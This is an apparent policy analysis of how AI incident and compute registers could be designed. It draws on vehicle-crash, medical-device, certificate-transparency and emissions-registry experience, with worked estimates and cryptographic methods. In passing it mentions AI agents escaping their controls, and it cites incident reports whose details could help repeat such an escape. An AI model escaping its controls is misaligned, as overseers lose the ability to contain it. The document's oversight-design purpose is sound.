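California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered a confidential portal for developers and the public but gave no incident figures. It is unclear whether any developer has filed a report there. New York's first summary is due a year after California's.

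Both summaries will combine and anonymise the incidents, so the public won't learn which AI models were involved, as CalMatters points out. The summaries will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, and officials don't have to review reports from the public. If California publishes a total of three incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the Hugging Face attack was one of them or how many other incidents are missing.

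### Estimating the total from two lists

Officials can estimate the missing incidents if they have two separate lists. New York will have them, because developers and members of the public can both report to DIGIT. The estimate is

N = (A × B) ÷ M

where A is the number of incidents on the developers' list, B is the number on the outsiders' list, M is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

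Suppose developers report 20 incidents, outsiders report 15, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50 incidents. Developers reported six of the 15 incidents outsiders reported, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 29 different incidents, so an estimated 21 are missing from both.

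Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them and see how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. Chandra Sekar and Deming applied the method to public records in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration* (1949). They compared the official register of births and deaths in an area near Calcutta with a list that interviewers had compiled by going house to house.

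The figure of 50 is very rough. A standard correction for short lists lowers it to 47, and allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from the 29 known incidents to about 67. The estimate depends just as much on matching reports correctly. If officials miss that one developer report and one public report describe the same event, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to 60. Such mistakes are likely when the form records a date and a short description but not the model involved.

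The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. That is rarely true. Dramatic incidents attract journalists, and a developer is more likely to report something that is already in the news. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low.

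Suppose 100 incidents occurred, 20 dramatic and 80 obscure. Each list includes 80 percent of the dramatic ones and 5 percent of the obscure ones, for a total of 20 incidents. About 13 appear on both lists. The formula gives (20 × 20) ÷ 13, or about 31, which is less than a third of the true total.

Chandra Sekar and Deming's remedy was to divide the population into similar groups and make a separate estimate for each. If the counts equal their averages, this gives the right answers in this example, 20 and 80. But the method requires a severity rating, which New York's form lacks, and more data than one year is likely to supply. The expected overlap among the obscure incidents is only a fifth of an incident, so in most years there would be no overlap and the formula would require dividing by zero.

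Some kinds of dependence bias the estimate upwards. An employee may go to DIGIT because the company decided not to report. If many reports to DIGIT arise this way, the lists overlap less than independent ones would. With an overlap of three instead of six, the estimate doubles to 100.

The EU Code makes the lists dependent by design. It calls for signatories to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models. This should make the developers' reports more complete, but it also means that they copy part of the outsiders' list. To adjust for this, officials could ask how the developer first learned of each incident. If it learned of one from outsiders, they would leave that incident out of both the developers' total and the overlap between the lists.

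Incidents that neither side could have reported are a harder problem, because two-list estimates leave them out. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for almost two months, and Services Australia doesn't seem to have known about it then either. News coverage also tends to put the same incidents on both lists, so an estimate for AI is more likely to be too low than too high, provided officials match the reports carefully.

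The present definitions may also produce too few reports for the method to work. If the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three breaches fall outside New York's law, there could be only one or two qualifying incidents in a typical year. DIGIT would get a more useful estimate if it also accepted voluntary reports of less serious events. California already encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold.

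### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a standing general order requiring companies to report certain crashes. It covers cars that drive themselves and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. For driver-assistance systems, a company had to report a qualifying crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes.

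There are more reports than crashes because a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet operator may each have to report the same collision, and companies also file updates. The agency's data therefore include a report version and a common identifier for reports about the same crash. New York would have a similar problem if an AI developer, an employee and a victim all reported the same attack.

The agency's first data release, in June 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, or 70 percent. This did not show that its system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. Better monitoring can make a company's record look worse. OpenAI similarly had a Medicare breach to disclose because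 it reviewed old runs, and a developer that never did so might appear to have a perfect record.

The order did not collect each company's mileage, so readers could not calculate crash rates. A company with ten crashes in two million miles has a higher rate (five per million miles) than one with 60 crashes in 50 million miles (1.2 per million). For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage might be the number of runs or the hours agents spend with internet access, and an incident register should collect one of these figures every quarter.

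The best-known false report under the order came from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise told the agency about the collision but left out the dragging, which the car's cameras had recorded. The agency fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and the company agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal case over the false report.

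Cruise had reported on time, and its entry would have looked complete in a register that recorded only a date and a short statement. The video showed what the report had left out. An AI incident report needs comparable evidence, such as the agent's log of commands, which the developer should preserve when it files the report and let officials inspect.

The agency relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle was towed away. Operators of self-driving cars can leave out crashes with minor property damage. These changes reduce paperwork, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could result from the new rules. Each entry in an incident ledger should state which version of the definition applied, so that analysts can compare incidents reported under the same definition.

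### Reports about medical devices

Medical-device reporting has a much longer history. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, found in *Medical Devices* (1986) that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA under the early system. Hospitals were also less likely to report the more serious problems, so officials can't assume that the worst incidents get reported.

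Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. This gave officials a second source, but hospitals send serious-injury reports mainly to the manufacturer, so the two sources are far from independent.

Some reports have arrived late despite the deadline. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 percent arrived within 30 days, and 9 percent took more than six months. Another 15 percent had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. With New York's form, officials would not be able to tell whether any report was late.

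For about two decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers report familiar problems in periodic summaries kept out of its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Kaiser Health News, 2019) revealed that the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the hidden files contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the database would have concluded that the staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data, covering about 5.7 million incidents.

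Summaries are reasonable for frequent, minor events, and the EU Code lets developers include several similar incidents in the report of the first. But readers may mistake the number of reports for the number of incidents. In the FDA's newer summary programme, which covers only malfunctions, each report appears in the public database and states how many events it represents. One report may cover hundreds of malfunctions, so anyone who wants the total has to add up those figures.

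## Protecting entries from alteration and controlling who reads them

The FDA's database misled surgeons about staplers because officials kept most of the reports where surgeons could not see them. A register can also mislead its readers if an official or an intruder changes an entry after the company has filed it. Dates are an obvious target, since a developer that reported an incident late would prefer the record to show an earlier date. Cryptography can expose such changes at very little cost. Deciding who should be able to read the entries is harder.

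### How an append-only record works

Readers of a ledger normally have to trust whoever runs the database not to rewrite old entries. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets them check. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use one to log website certificates and note that the method would work for any digital data. An office that ran an AI register this way would take four steps:

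1. It computes a hash (a short code) of each entry.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until a single hash remains. This is the root.
3. It signs and dates the root and publishes it.
4. It adds new entries at the end and publishes a new root, for example every day.

Suppose the register has seven entries, and a developer wants to confirm that the fourth is still the one it filed. The developer hashes its own copy, and the office supplies three more hashes: one for entry 3, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 7 together. The developer combines its own hash with the one for entry 3, the result with the one for entries 1 and 2, and that result with the one for entries 5 to 7. The final number should match the published root. If anyone had changed a single digit of entry 4, the two numbers would be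 completely different.

A reader needs about log2(n) hashes to check one entry among n. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Checking one of the example model's 70 million hourly chip receipts would take 27 hashes. New York's list of large developers will be so short that it hardly needs a tree, and DIGIT could publish the hash of every entry instead.

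Readers can also check that the office only adds to the record. Someone who saved the root when the register had four entries needs one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7, to calculate the root for all seven. If the office had deleted or reworded any of the first four, the result would not match the current root. For a million entries, this check takes at most 21 hashes. To correct entry 4, the office has to add an eighth entry that refers to it, and both stay in the record.

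The tree doesn't stop the office from keeping two versions of the register and showing them to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it for other methods to solve. A simple remedy is to print the root in an official gazette and have universities, rival developers or other states save copies and compare them. Two different signed roots for the same moment would prove that the office had cheated. The office should also give developers a signed, dated receipt for each entry they file, which they could produce if the entry never appeared in the tree.

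### What public logs of website certificates have caught

Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. The companies that issue them, called certificate authorities, are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the site's address. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers now refuse a certificate without proof that at least two logs have received it. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

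In 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it hadn't ordered, according to *Misissued certificates*, a post by the browser company Opera. The issuer, a large security company called Symantec, investigated and reported 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) said that Google staff then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first count had included less than 1 percent of the total.

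After this case, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In March 2017, after another investigation, Google concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates and announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting its existing ones. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) notes that Symantec strongly objected. Google could impose this penalty without going to court because it controls a widely used browser.

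A later case shows how an error can go unnoticed in a public log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare internet service, without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that warns its customers about such certificates, but it didn't send alerts for numerical addresses, and the company had too many certificates to review by hand. Outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, and Cloudflare mishandled two of their reports before acting on a third. Fina said it had been testing its systems, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

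Certificate Transparency depends on someone outside the issuer who knows which certificates are genuine and checks the logs. Google, for example, knows which certificates it ordered. Outsiders could check some facts in an AI register the same way. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it rented to a developer, and an outside evaluator knows whether it tested a model. But usually nobody outside the company knows the total training compute, so a false figure could stay in a public log for years with no obvious person to challenge it. Certificate Transparency also depends on browsers rejecting unlogged certificates. The closest equivalent for AI would be customers refusing to use unregistered models, which New York doesn't require them to do.

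### Committing to a secret compute figure

A developer can put a confidential figure on record without revealing it by filing a hash commitment. The developer writes a short document, such as "Example model, 1.008 × 10^26 operations, training finished 3 March 2027", and adds a long random number. It hashes the two together and files only the hash, which the office adds to its log. If an auditor later needs the figure, the developer hands over the document and the random number. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with the logged hash.

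The random number is essential because there are only 270 figures with two significant digits from 10^25 up to 10^28. Without it, an outsider who could guess the rest of the wording could hash all 270 versions in well under a second and see which one matched.

A match proves that nobody has changed the figure since the developer filed it, but not that the figure was true. If the developer used 1.008 × 10^26 operations but committed to 6 × 10^25, the auditor would still find a match.

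The commitment is still useful because the developer has to settle on a figure before it knows what other evidence officials will find. If cloud bills later point to 10^26 operations, a developer that committed to a different figure can't claim it reported 10^26 all along. The same method would help with site inspections, where inspectors depend on job records that the developer could have edited. If the developer had filed a hash of those records every night, inspectors who arrived months later could tell whether anyone had changed them since. They still couldn't tell whether the software had recorded the jobs accurately in the first place.

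The office should accept only one commitment per model and reporting period, with the model's name visible, because a developer could otherwise file several and later open whichever suited it. If a developer claims to have lost the random number, the law should treat that as a failure to file. For an itemised entry, the developer could commit to each line separately, which would let an auditor check the chip-hours without seeing how much synthetic data the developer used.

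### A public log compared with a blockchain

A blockchain also links its entries with hashes, but many computers with different owners keep copies of it and follow a shared procedure to decide what to add. No single operator can show different histories to different readers or quietly refuse an entry. The record survives if one operator shuts down, which matters when a new administration can abandon its predecessor's reporting scheme within days.

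A blockchain's advantages matter most where nobody has the authority to keep the record. A cryptocurrency, for example, has to stop people spending the same coin twice without a bank to check the balance. Entries in an AI register can't be spent, and the law puts a public office in charge of keeping them. Outsiders who save copies and compare roots would detect a second version of the register, and signed receipts would expose an entry that the office left out. A blockchain could prevent both problems, whereas a log can only reveal them afterwards, but that is probably enough for a government office that courts and legislators can hold to account.

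The blockchain also costs more, because somebody has to pay transaction fees or persuade enough organisations to run the computers. On some networks, an entry takes an hour or so to become reliably final. If a company accidentally filed a trade secret or an employee's home address, removing it from thousands of copies would be practically impossible, whereas the operator of a log can delete the text and keep its hash. In a closed blockchain, a few approved organisations run all the computers, which is cheaper, but readers have to trust those organisations much as they would trust the watchers of a public log. A single log with several independent watchers therefore seems the better choice. An office that wanted extra protection could also write the log's daily root to an existing blockchain, which would require one small transaction a day.

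### The thefts of EU emission allowances

Neither design would stop a thief who logs in with the owner's password, which is roughly what happened in the EU's carbon market in 2010 and 2011. Companies in that market trade emission allowances, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each country then had its own registry of accounts, and a central EU log also recorded every transfer. I4CE's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011), a brief from a French climate research institute, describes this arrangement and compares the registries to a banking system. The log automatically checked transfers for irregularities, but a thief's transfer made with the right credentials would look like any other.

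The attacks seem to have begun in early 2010. *Hacker attacks the European Union's carbon registries*, a news item from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, describes attempts on 17 registries and losses of about €3 million, including about 250,000 allowances from the German registry. On 16 November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian branch of the cement maker Holcim. The Romanian magazine Business Review, citing Reuters, quotes a European Commission spokeswoman as saying there were reports of a virus called Nimkey, which can steal login details. According to Carbon Pulse's *LafargeHolcim to appeal Romanian court's dismissal of stolen EUA lawsuit*, the allowances passed through accounts in several countries within hours and ended up on exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam. Authorities later returned about 695,000 of them, and Holcim valued the rest at about €15 million.

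In January 2011 another 475,000 allowances disappeared from the Czech registry. One victim, Blackstone Global Venture, told The Wall Street Journal (2011) that hackers had changed the ownership details of accounts while the registry's staff were out of the building. The company said the registry's operator didn't notice the theft, which was discovered only when the company checked its account. EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* put the losses from the latest attacks at up to two million allowances.

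The Commission suspended transfers in every national registry on the evening of 19 January. Companies could still receive allowances from governments and surrender them to cover their emissions, according to the notice reproduced in OPCOM's *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011). The halt was to last at least a week. The Commission judged 14 of the 27 registries "not up to scratch", as Environmental Law Reporter's *European Union Fights Carbon Offset Market Theft* records, and kept each closed until it could show adequate security. Only 15 had reopened by 7 March, nearly seven weeks later, according to OPCOM's *Update on transitional measure* (2011). By then two exchanges had decided to stop trading allowances for immediate delivery, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Climex and APX-ENDEX to stop spot carbon trading and clearing services*.

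In 2012 a single registry run by the European Commission replaced the national emissions trading registries. The Commission's *Questions & Answers On Emissions Trading* (2011) describes the planned protections. Users would need a password and a second form of identification, a second person would have to approve each transaction, and the user would have to confirm it through a separate channel. Most transfers would take 26 hours to complete. The seller could cancel within the first 24, and the administrator would have the last two to carry out the cancellation. National administrators could freeze suspicious accounts, and Europol, the EU's police agency, would get permanent read-only access.

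Once a transfer of emissions allowances became final, nobody could reverse it, and an honest buyer would keep the allowances even if they had been stolen. This protected the market at the expense of theft victims, who would have to claim compensation or an equal number of allowances instead. EU auditors found in 2015 that security had improved but some problems remained, according to Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015).

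An AI register holds nothing as easy to sell as an allowance, but an intruder with a developer's password could still read the developer's secrets, file a false incident report or replace its emergency contacts. Two-factor login and a second person's approval would suit New York's portal. The 26-hour delay would suit changes of contacts or ownership, if the portal also notified the old contacts at once. It would not suit incident reports, because it would use up more than a third of the 72 hours a developer has to file. DIGIT should accept incident reports immediately and let the developer disown a false one later.

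### Who can read the entries now

Holcim's case also shows that confidentiality can shut out the person with the best reason to read the records. The central log recorded where the stolen allowances went, but the Commission refused to tell Holcim because transaction data were confidential for five years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016) sets out the rules, under which only police and tax authorities, the EU's anti-fraud office, Europol and registry administrators could obtain the data. The anti-fraud office eventually sent Romanian prosecutors 300 gigabytes of data. Holcim sued the Commission and lost, partly because the authorities were free to pass information on to victims. The court also found that the Commission had no power to block the allowances in this case, so even a reader with full access to the log could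 not have got the Commission to freeze them.

New York's law keeps sensitive information confidential by default. DIGIT's published list of developers omits their contact details, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Section 1422, as published in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), keeps a report exempt if DIGIT passes it to another government body. DIGIT must also restrict reports about internal use of models to authorised staff. The exemption for assessments of internal risk cites section 1421, but section 1422 is the one that requires the quarterly summaries to be sent. This may be a drafting slip, and someone seeking the summaries could try to exploit it.

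Section 1428 contains no such exemption for the disclosure statements themselves. If DIGIT publishes only company names, a journalist could presumably request the addresses and owners under the public records law, though that law's general exceptions for trade secrets and privacy might cover some of them.

The restricted section of the EU's high-risk database covers police, migration and border-control systems, and the people affected by these systems often have difficulty discovering errors by other means. Hadfield and colleagues proposed keeping developers' confidential disclosures in a secure office within a department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, but accepted that some information might deserve publication later.

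### Secrets, thieves and outside readers

Trade secrets are a better reason to hide some fields than others. A rival that learns a model's total compute can work out roughly what the training cost, which it may be able to estimate anyway. An itemised entry would reveal much more, such as how the developer divided its chips between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Publishing those details could reward copying and would give developers another reason to file vague figures.

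A register also puts every developer's secrets in one place, so a thief who breaks into it could get the cluster locations and security weaknesses of the whole industry. Incident reports are particularly dangerous in the first few weeks, because an account of how an AI agent escaped its controls may help someone repeat the escape. If the register holds only descriptions of models, a thief can't steal the models themselves from it. Hash commitments give more protection, because companies keep their documents and the office holds only the hashes. However, officials would then have to ask each company to open its commitment before they could compare figures or notice an implausible one.

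Outside readers have found errors that the responsible organisations missed. Google took a few minutes to find certificates that Symantec's own investigation had overlooked, and an account holder noticed the Czech theft before the registry did. Outsiders also compiled the list of overdue clinical trials that the FDA could have made itself. Almost any reader could have spotted the impossible electricity figures in the EU's data-centre reports if the reports had been public.

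Secrecy therefore seems justified for security details and for recent incidents that others could copy. It is much harder to justify for company names, filing dates and the status of each company's duties, because this information is of little use to thieves and lets outsiders find missing or late entries.

### Tiered access

Tiered access gives each group of readers the fields that it can use to find errors, and no more. The carbon market already works this way. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists what the public can see today, including companies' verified emissions and whether they complied. Under the rules in Holcim's case, the authorities could also ask for anonymised transaction data to look for suspicious patterns, and needed a specific reason to see the rest. An AI register could have four tiers:

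| Reader | Fields | Errors this reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Developers, released models, thresholds crossed, filing dates, status of duties, hashes of confidential entries | Missing companies or models, late filings |
| Approved researchers and auditors | Itemised compute, incident reports without personal details | Wrong sums, implausible utilisation, duplicate incidents |
| Officials who run the register | Full compute entries, risk summaries, evidence behind incident reports | Conflicts with chip records and cloud bills |
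| A few named officials | Cluster locations, security measures, weaknesses not yet fixed | False claims about security |

The middle tiers create some risk of leaks, so the register should record who opened each confidential entry and when. That record should also go into the append-only log, because an insider who leaks a document has a reason to erase the evidence. Someone also has to choose which researchers get access, and companies will probably object to critics. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for either the office or the industry to pick only friendly researchers.

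New York could set up part of this scheme under its current law. DIGIT can already publish more than names, and it may share incident reports with other government bodies, which might include the research centre at Binghamton, a state university. Section 1422 doesn't mention access for independent researchers, so giving them access would probably require an amendment.

New York's exemption for incident reports has no end date. The law could instead open incident reports and itemised compute entries to the public after a fixed period, such as three years, unless the developer showed that a particular detail was still dangerous. An account of a weakness that every developer fixed years ago is of little use to an attacker, and a compute entry loses much of its commercial value once newer models have replaced the one it describes. If the office had published each entry's hash on the day of filing,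 readers could check that the released text was the original.

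## How emissions registries obtain measured figures

A tamper-proof register preserves false figures as well as true ones, so its accuracy depends heavily on where the figures come from. In the US Acid Rain Program, most figures come from instruments. Congress created the program in 1990 to cut the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that power plants release. By 2015 its sulphur dioxide rules covered 3,520 generating units at 1,226 sites. A plant must give up one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, and can buy allowances from other plants or save spare ones for later years.

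### From the smokestack to the yearly deduction

The U.S. Code requires owners to install a continuous monitor on each unit, though units that share a stack can share a monitor. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the stack, and another measures how fast the gas flows. The plant's computer multiplies the two:

E = 1.66 × 10^-7 × C × Q

where E is pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour, C is the concentration in parts per million and Q is the flow in cubic feet per hour. A unit with a concentration of 200 parts per million and a flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour emits about 2,000 pounds, or one US ton. If the monitor takes too few readings in an hour, that hour doesn't count as measured, according to the regulations as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

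Every three months, the plant sends these hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's software runs thousands of checks on the file, and the plant can't submit it until it has corrected any critical error. *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, describes these checks, which cover missing fields, arithmetic, and whether the results of each equipment test support the plant's claim that it passed. The EU's data-centre database accepted operators' impossible electricity figures without requiring such corrections. The emissions data are also public, so outsiders can repeat the arithmetic.

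After the year ends, officials compare each plant's total emissions with the allowances in its account. EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts* gives the calendar for 2025 emissions. Plants had until 30 January 2026 to file the last quarter's data and until 2 March to buy any allowances they still needed. The accounts then stayed frozen until the plant, or EPA in early May, ran the final calculation. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* explains that used allowances go into a permanent retirement account, oldest first unless the plant chooses others.

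### Testing the monitors

Plants test the monitors in three ways. Every day, they feed in two gases of known concentration and check the monitor's readings. Every quarter, they use three gases, at the low, middle and high end of the monitor's range, because an instrument can be accurate at one level and wrong at another. Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas with a separate, EPA-approved method and compare the results with the monitor's.

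The monitor's readings normally have to agree with those from the separate method to within 10 percent. A monitor that does better than 7.5 percent needs only one such test a year, which gives plants a reason to buy good equipment. If the monitor consistently reads low, the plant must also scale up its later figures. For example, if the testers measure 200 parts per million on average and the monitor shows 190, the plant multiplies its readings by 1 + 10 ÷ 190, or about 1.05. The plant can't scale its figures down if the monitor reads high. This rule corrects small but consistent understatements, which accounting for computation handles badly.

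The inspector general's staff examined 77 randomly chosen units with monitors for both pollutants, and recalculated 234,250 test results from January 2016 to March 2018. About 99 percent were passes, and the data the plants had reported supported every pass and failure. In about 2.4 percent of cases, the plant had named the wrong one of two acceptable standards. Eight daily results were inconsistent because three plants had later changed the monitor settings on file without recalculating the old tests. An AI register could easily have the same problem. If a developer corrects the peak speed of its chips, the register's software should recalculate every compute entry that used the old figure.

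This audit shows that the plants' reported results were consistent with their own data, but not that the data were true. Checking that takes a site visit, and EPA visited only 16 sites between the start of 2016 and June 2018. At that rate, it would take nearly 190 years to visit every plant once, although EPA did choose plants with high emissions. Nine of the ten states that the inspector general's staff contacted did no full field audits. The 16 visits led to 50 recommendations, and EPA could have made almost none of them without visiting. Most concerned careless work, such as outdated plans, poor maintenance logs or mistakes in filling gaps in the data, rather than cheating.

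Cost doesn't seem a good excuse for not visiting every site. EPA spent $7,500 to $11,500 per audit, so visiting all of the roughly 1,200 sites once would have cost about $9 million to $14 million.

The tests also depend on the reference gases. In 2009 the inspector general found that EPA had no reasonable assurance that these gases were accurate. A monitor calibrated with a mislabelled cylinder could pass every daily test and still be wrong. EPA responded by setting up a programme to check the gases.

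### The missing-data rule

Monitors break down, and a plant that could leave those hours blank would need fewer allowances. The law therefore requires EPA to treat a unit with no acceptable data as running "in an uncontrolled manner", as if it had no pollution controls. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* implements this by requiring the plant to fill each gap with a figure that depends on how long the gap lasted and on the monitor's availability, roughly the share of the past year's operating hours with valid data.

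Suppose the monitor at the example unit fails for 30 hours. During the outage, the unit actually emits one ton an hour, at 200 parts per million. In the 720 valid hours before the failure, 90 percent of readings were at or below 260 parts per million, 95 percent were at or below 290, and the highest was 400. The highest concentration the unit could emit with its fuel is 2,000 parts per million.

| Monitor availability | Figure used for each missing hour | Parts per million | Tons recorded |
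|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 260 | 39 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 95th percentile | 290 | 43.5 |
| 80 to 90 percent | Highest reading | 400 | 60 |
| Below 80 percent | Highest concentration the unit could emit | 2,000 | 300 |

The true figure is 30 tons, so a plant with a reliable monitor pays for nine tons it didn't emit, and one with a very poor monitor pays for 270. Officials don't have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off deliberately.

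The rule is less strict for short gaps. If availability is at least 95 percent and the gap lasts no more than 24 hours, the plant fills it with the average of the readings from the hour before and the hour after. This is fair for an honest breakdown, but a plant could also cheat by switching off its monitor and its pollution controls together for 20 hours at a time, since a monitor with 95 percent availability can miss 438 hours a year. Someone reading the hourly record would probably notice if this happened often.

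The rule also works only if allowances are valuable. In the mid-2000s, when allowances reached $500 each, 270 extra tons would have cost $135,000. By the late 2010s, allowances sold at auction for less than a dollar, so the same 270 tons would have cost less than $270.

### The automatic penalty and the compliance record

A plant without enough allowances owes a penalty for every excess ton. The penalty is payable by law "without demand", so no official has to decide whether to pursue it. Congress set it at $2,000 per ton in 1990 dollars, and the Federal Register (2025) notice lists it as $5,200 for the 2026 compliance year. A plant that is 100 tons short would pay $520,000 and lose 100 allowances from a later year. The FDA, by contrast, has to send letters and notices before it can fine anyone for failing to submit trial results.

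Every plant in the program held enough allowances in 2022, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*, although that figure may leave out later corrections to the data. EPA's *2019 Power Sector Programs* also reported 100 percent compliance. This is a much better record than that of clinical trials, but it was easier to achieve because allowances far exceeded emissions. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) put sulphur dioxide emissions from the power plants it covers at 852,000 tons in 2022, 93 percent below the 1995 level and less than a tenth of the roughly nine million allowances issued each year. The compliance rate can also be no more accurate than the monitors, because it compares allowances with reported tons.

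### Estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory has much weaker evidence for its entries. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above certain size and usage thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. Those that have monitoring data must use them, but the law does not require factories to install monitors, and those without the data may file a reasonable estimate.

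Many estimates use an emission factor, a typical release per unit of activity. If a factory processes 10,000 tons of material and the factor is 0.3 pounds per ton, it reports 3,000 pounds, even if a faulty valve leaked twice that amount. Estimating a training run's compute by assuming 50 percent utilisation is the same kind of shortcut. In 2006 EPA's inspector general criticised the quality of many of the agency's emission factors and found that people were relying on them for decisions the factors couldn't support.

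*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA's pollution monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations. This raises suspicion of misreporting but does not prove it, because the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, the weather affects their readings, and the inventory leaves out smaller sources.

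The second test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally varying quantities. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 percent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent or round numbers tend to depart from this pattern. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical had mostly low first digits, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the reported emissions to look similar. For lead and nitric acid, they did not.

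Later results are more favourable. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, re-examined lead data using similar digit tests and a change in regulation. Across the whole inventory, the first digits also fit Benford's law, which suggests that invented figures are not widespread. But the test can't detect a uniform error. If every factory reported half its true emissions, the digits would fit the law just as well. The test could therefore miss an emission factor that is half what it should be, or a utilisation figure that is always too low. It is unclear whether any official review since 2006 has tested the whole inventory against measurements.

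Digit tests would be useless on the handful of yearly totals in an AI register. They might work on the thousands of individual jobs behind those totals, because the jobs range from a few chip-hours to millions. An AI register would do better to copy the code on the inventory's form that shows whether each figure came from monitoring, a calculation or an emission factor. A similar code on compute entries would at least show officials which utilisation figures the developer measured and which it assumed.

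### Private verifiers in the EU

The EU's emissions trading system also allows estimates, and most sites calculate their carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn instead of measuring it in the stack. Each year the operator files an emissions report, which a private verifier examines. According to European Accreditation, a national body accredits the verifiers by assessing whether they are competent.

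The verifier checks the operator's data, usually visits the site, and must be reasonably confident that any error in the total is below a threshold, normally 5 percent, or 2 percent at sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. At a site that reports 400,000 tonnes, an error of just under 20,000 tonnes could pass, which is worth €1.4 million at €70 an allowance. These thresholds are loose for a market but much tighter than the 30 percent error that the European Commission accepts for training compute. If an operator files no verified report, the authorities make a cautious estimate of its emissions, which serves much the same purpose as the American missing-data rule.

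The European Court of Auditors (2015) found significant weaknesses in how the EU and its members ran the system from 2008 to 2012. According to Carbon Pulse's summary, authorities did not check verifiers adequately or inspect enough sites, and countries applied the monitoring and reporting rules differently. Common EU rules on verification took effect in 2013, so these findings are weak evidence of how well the system works today. They do show that the reliability of a verified entry depends on how well the verifier is supervised. Operators also choose and pay their own verifiers, a conflict of interest that an experiment in Gujarat, India, tried to reduce.

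### A monitor for computation

For AI compute, the closest equivalent to a smokestack monitor would be an on-chip counter that signs a record of its count every hour. Until tamper-resistant counters exist, a registry would have to rely on the cluster's scheduling records.

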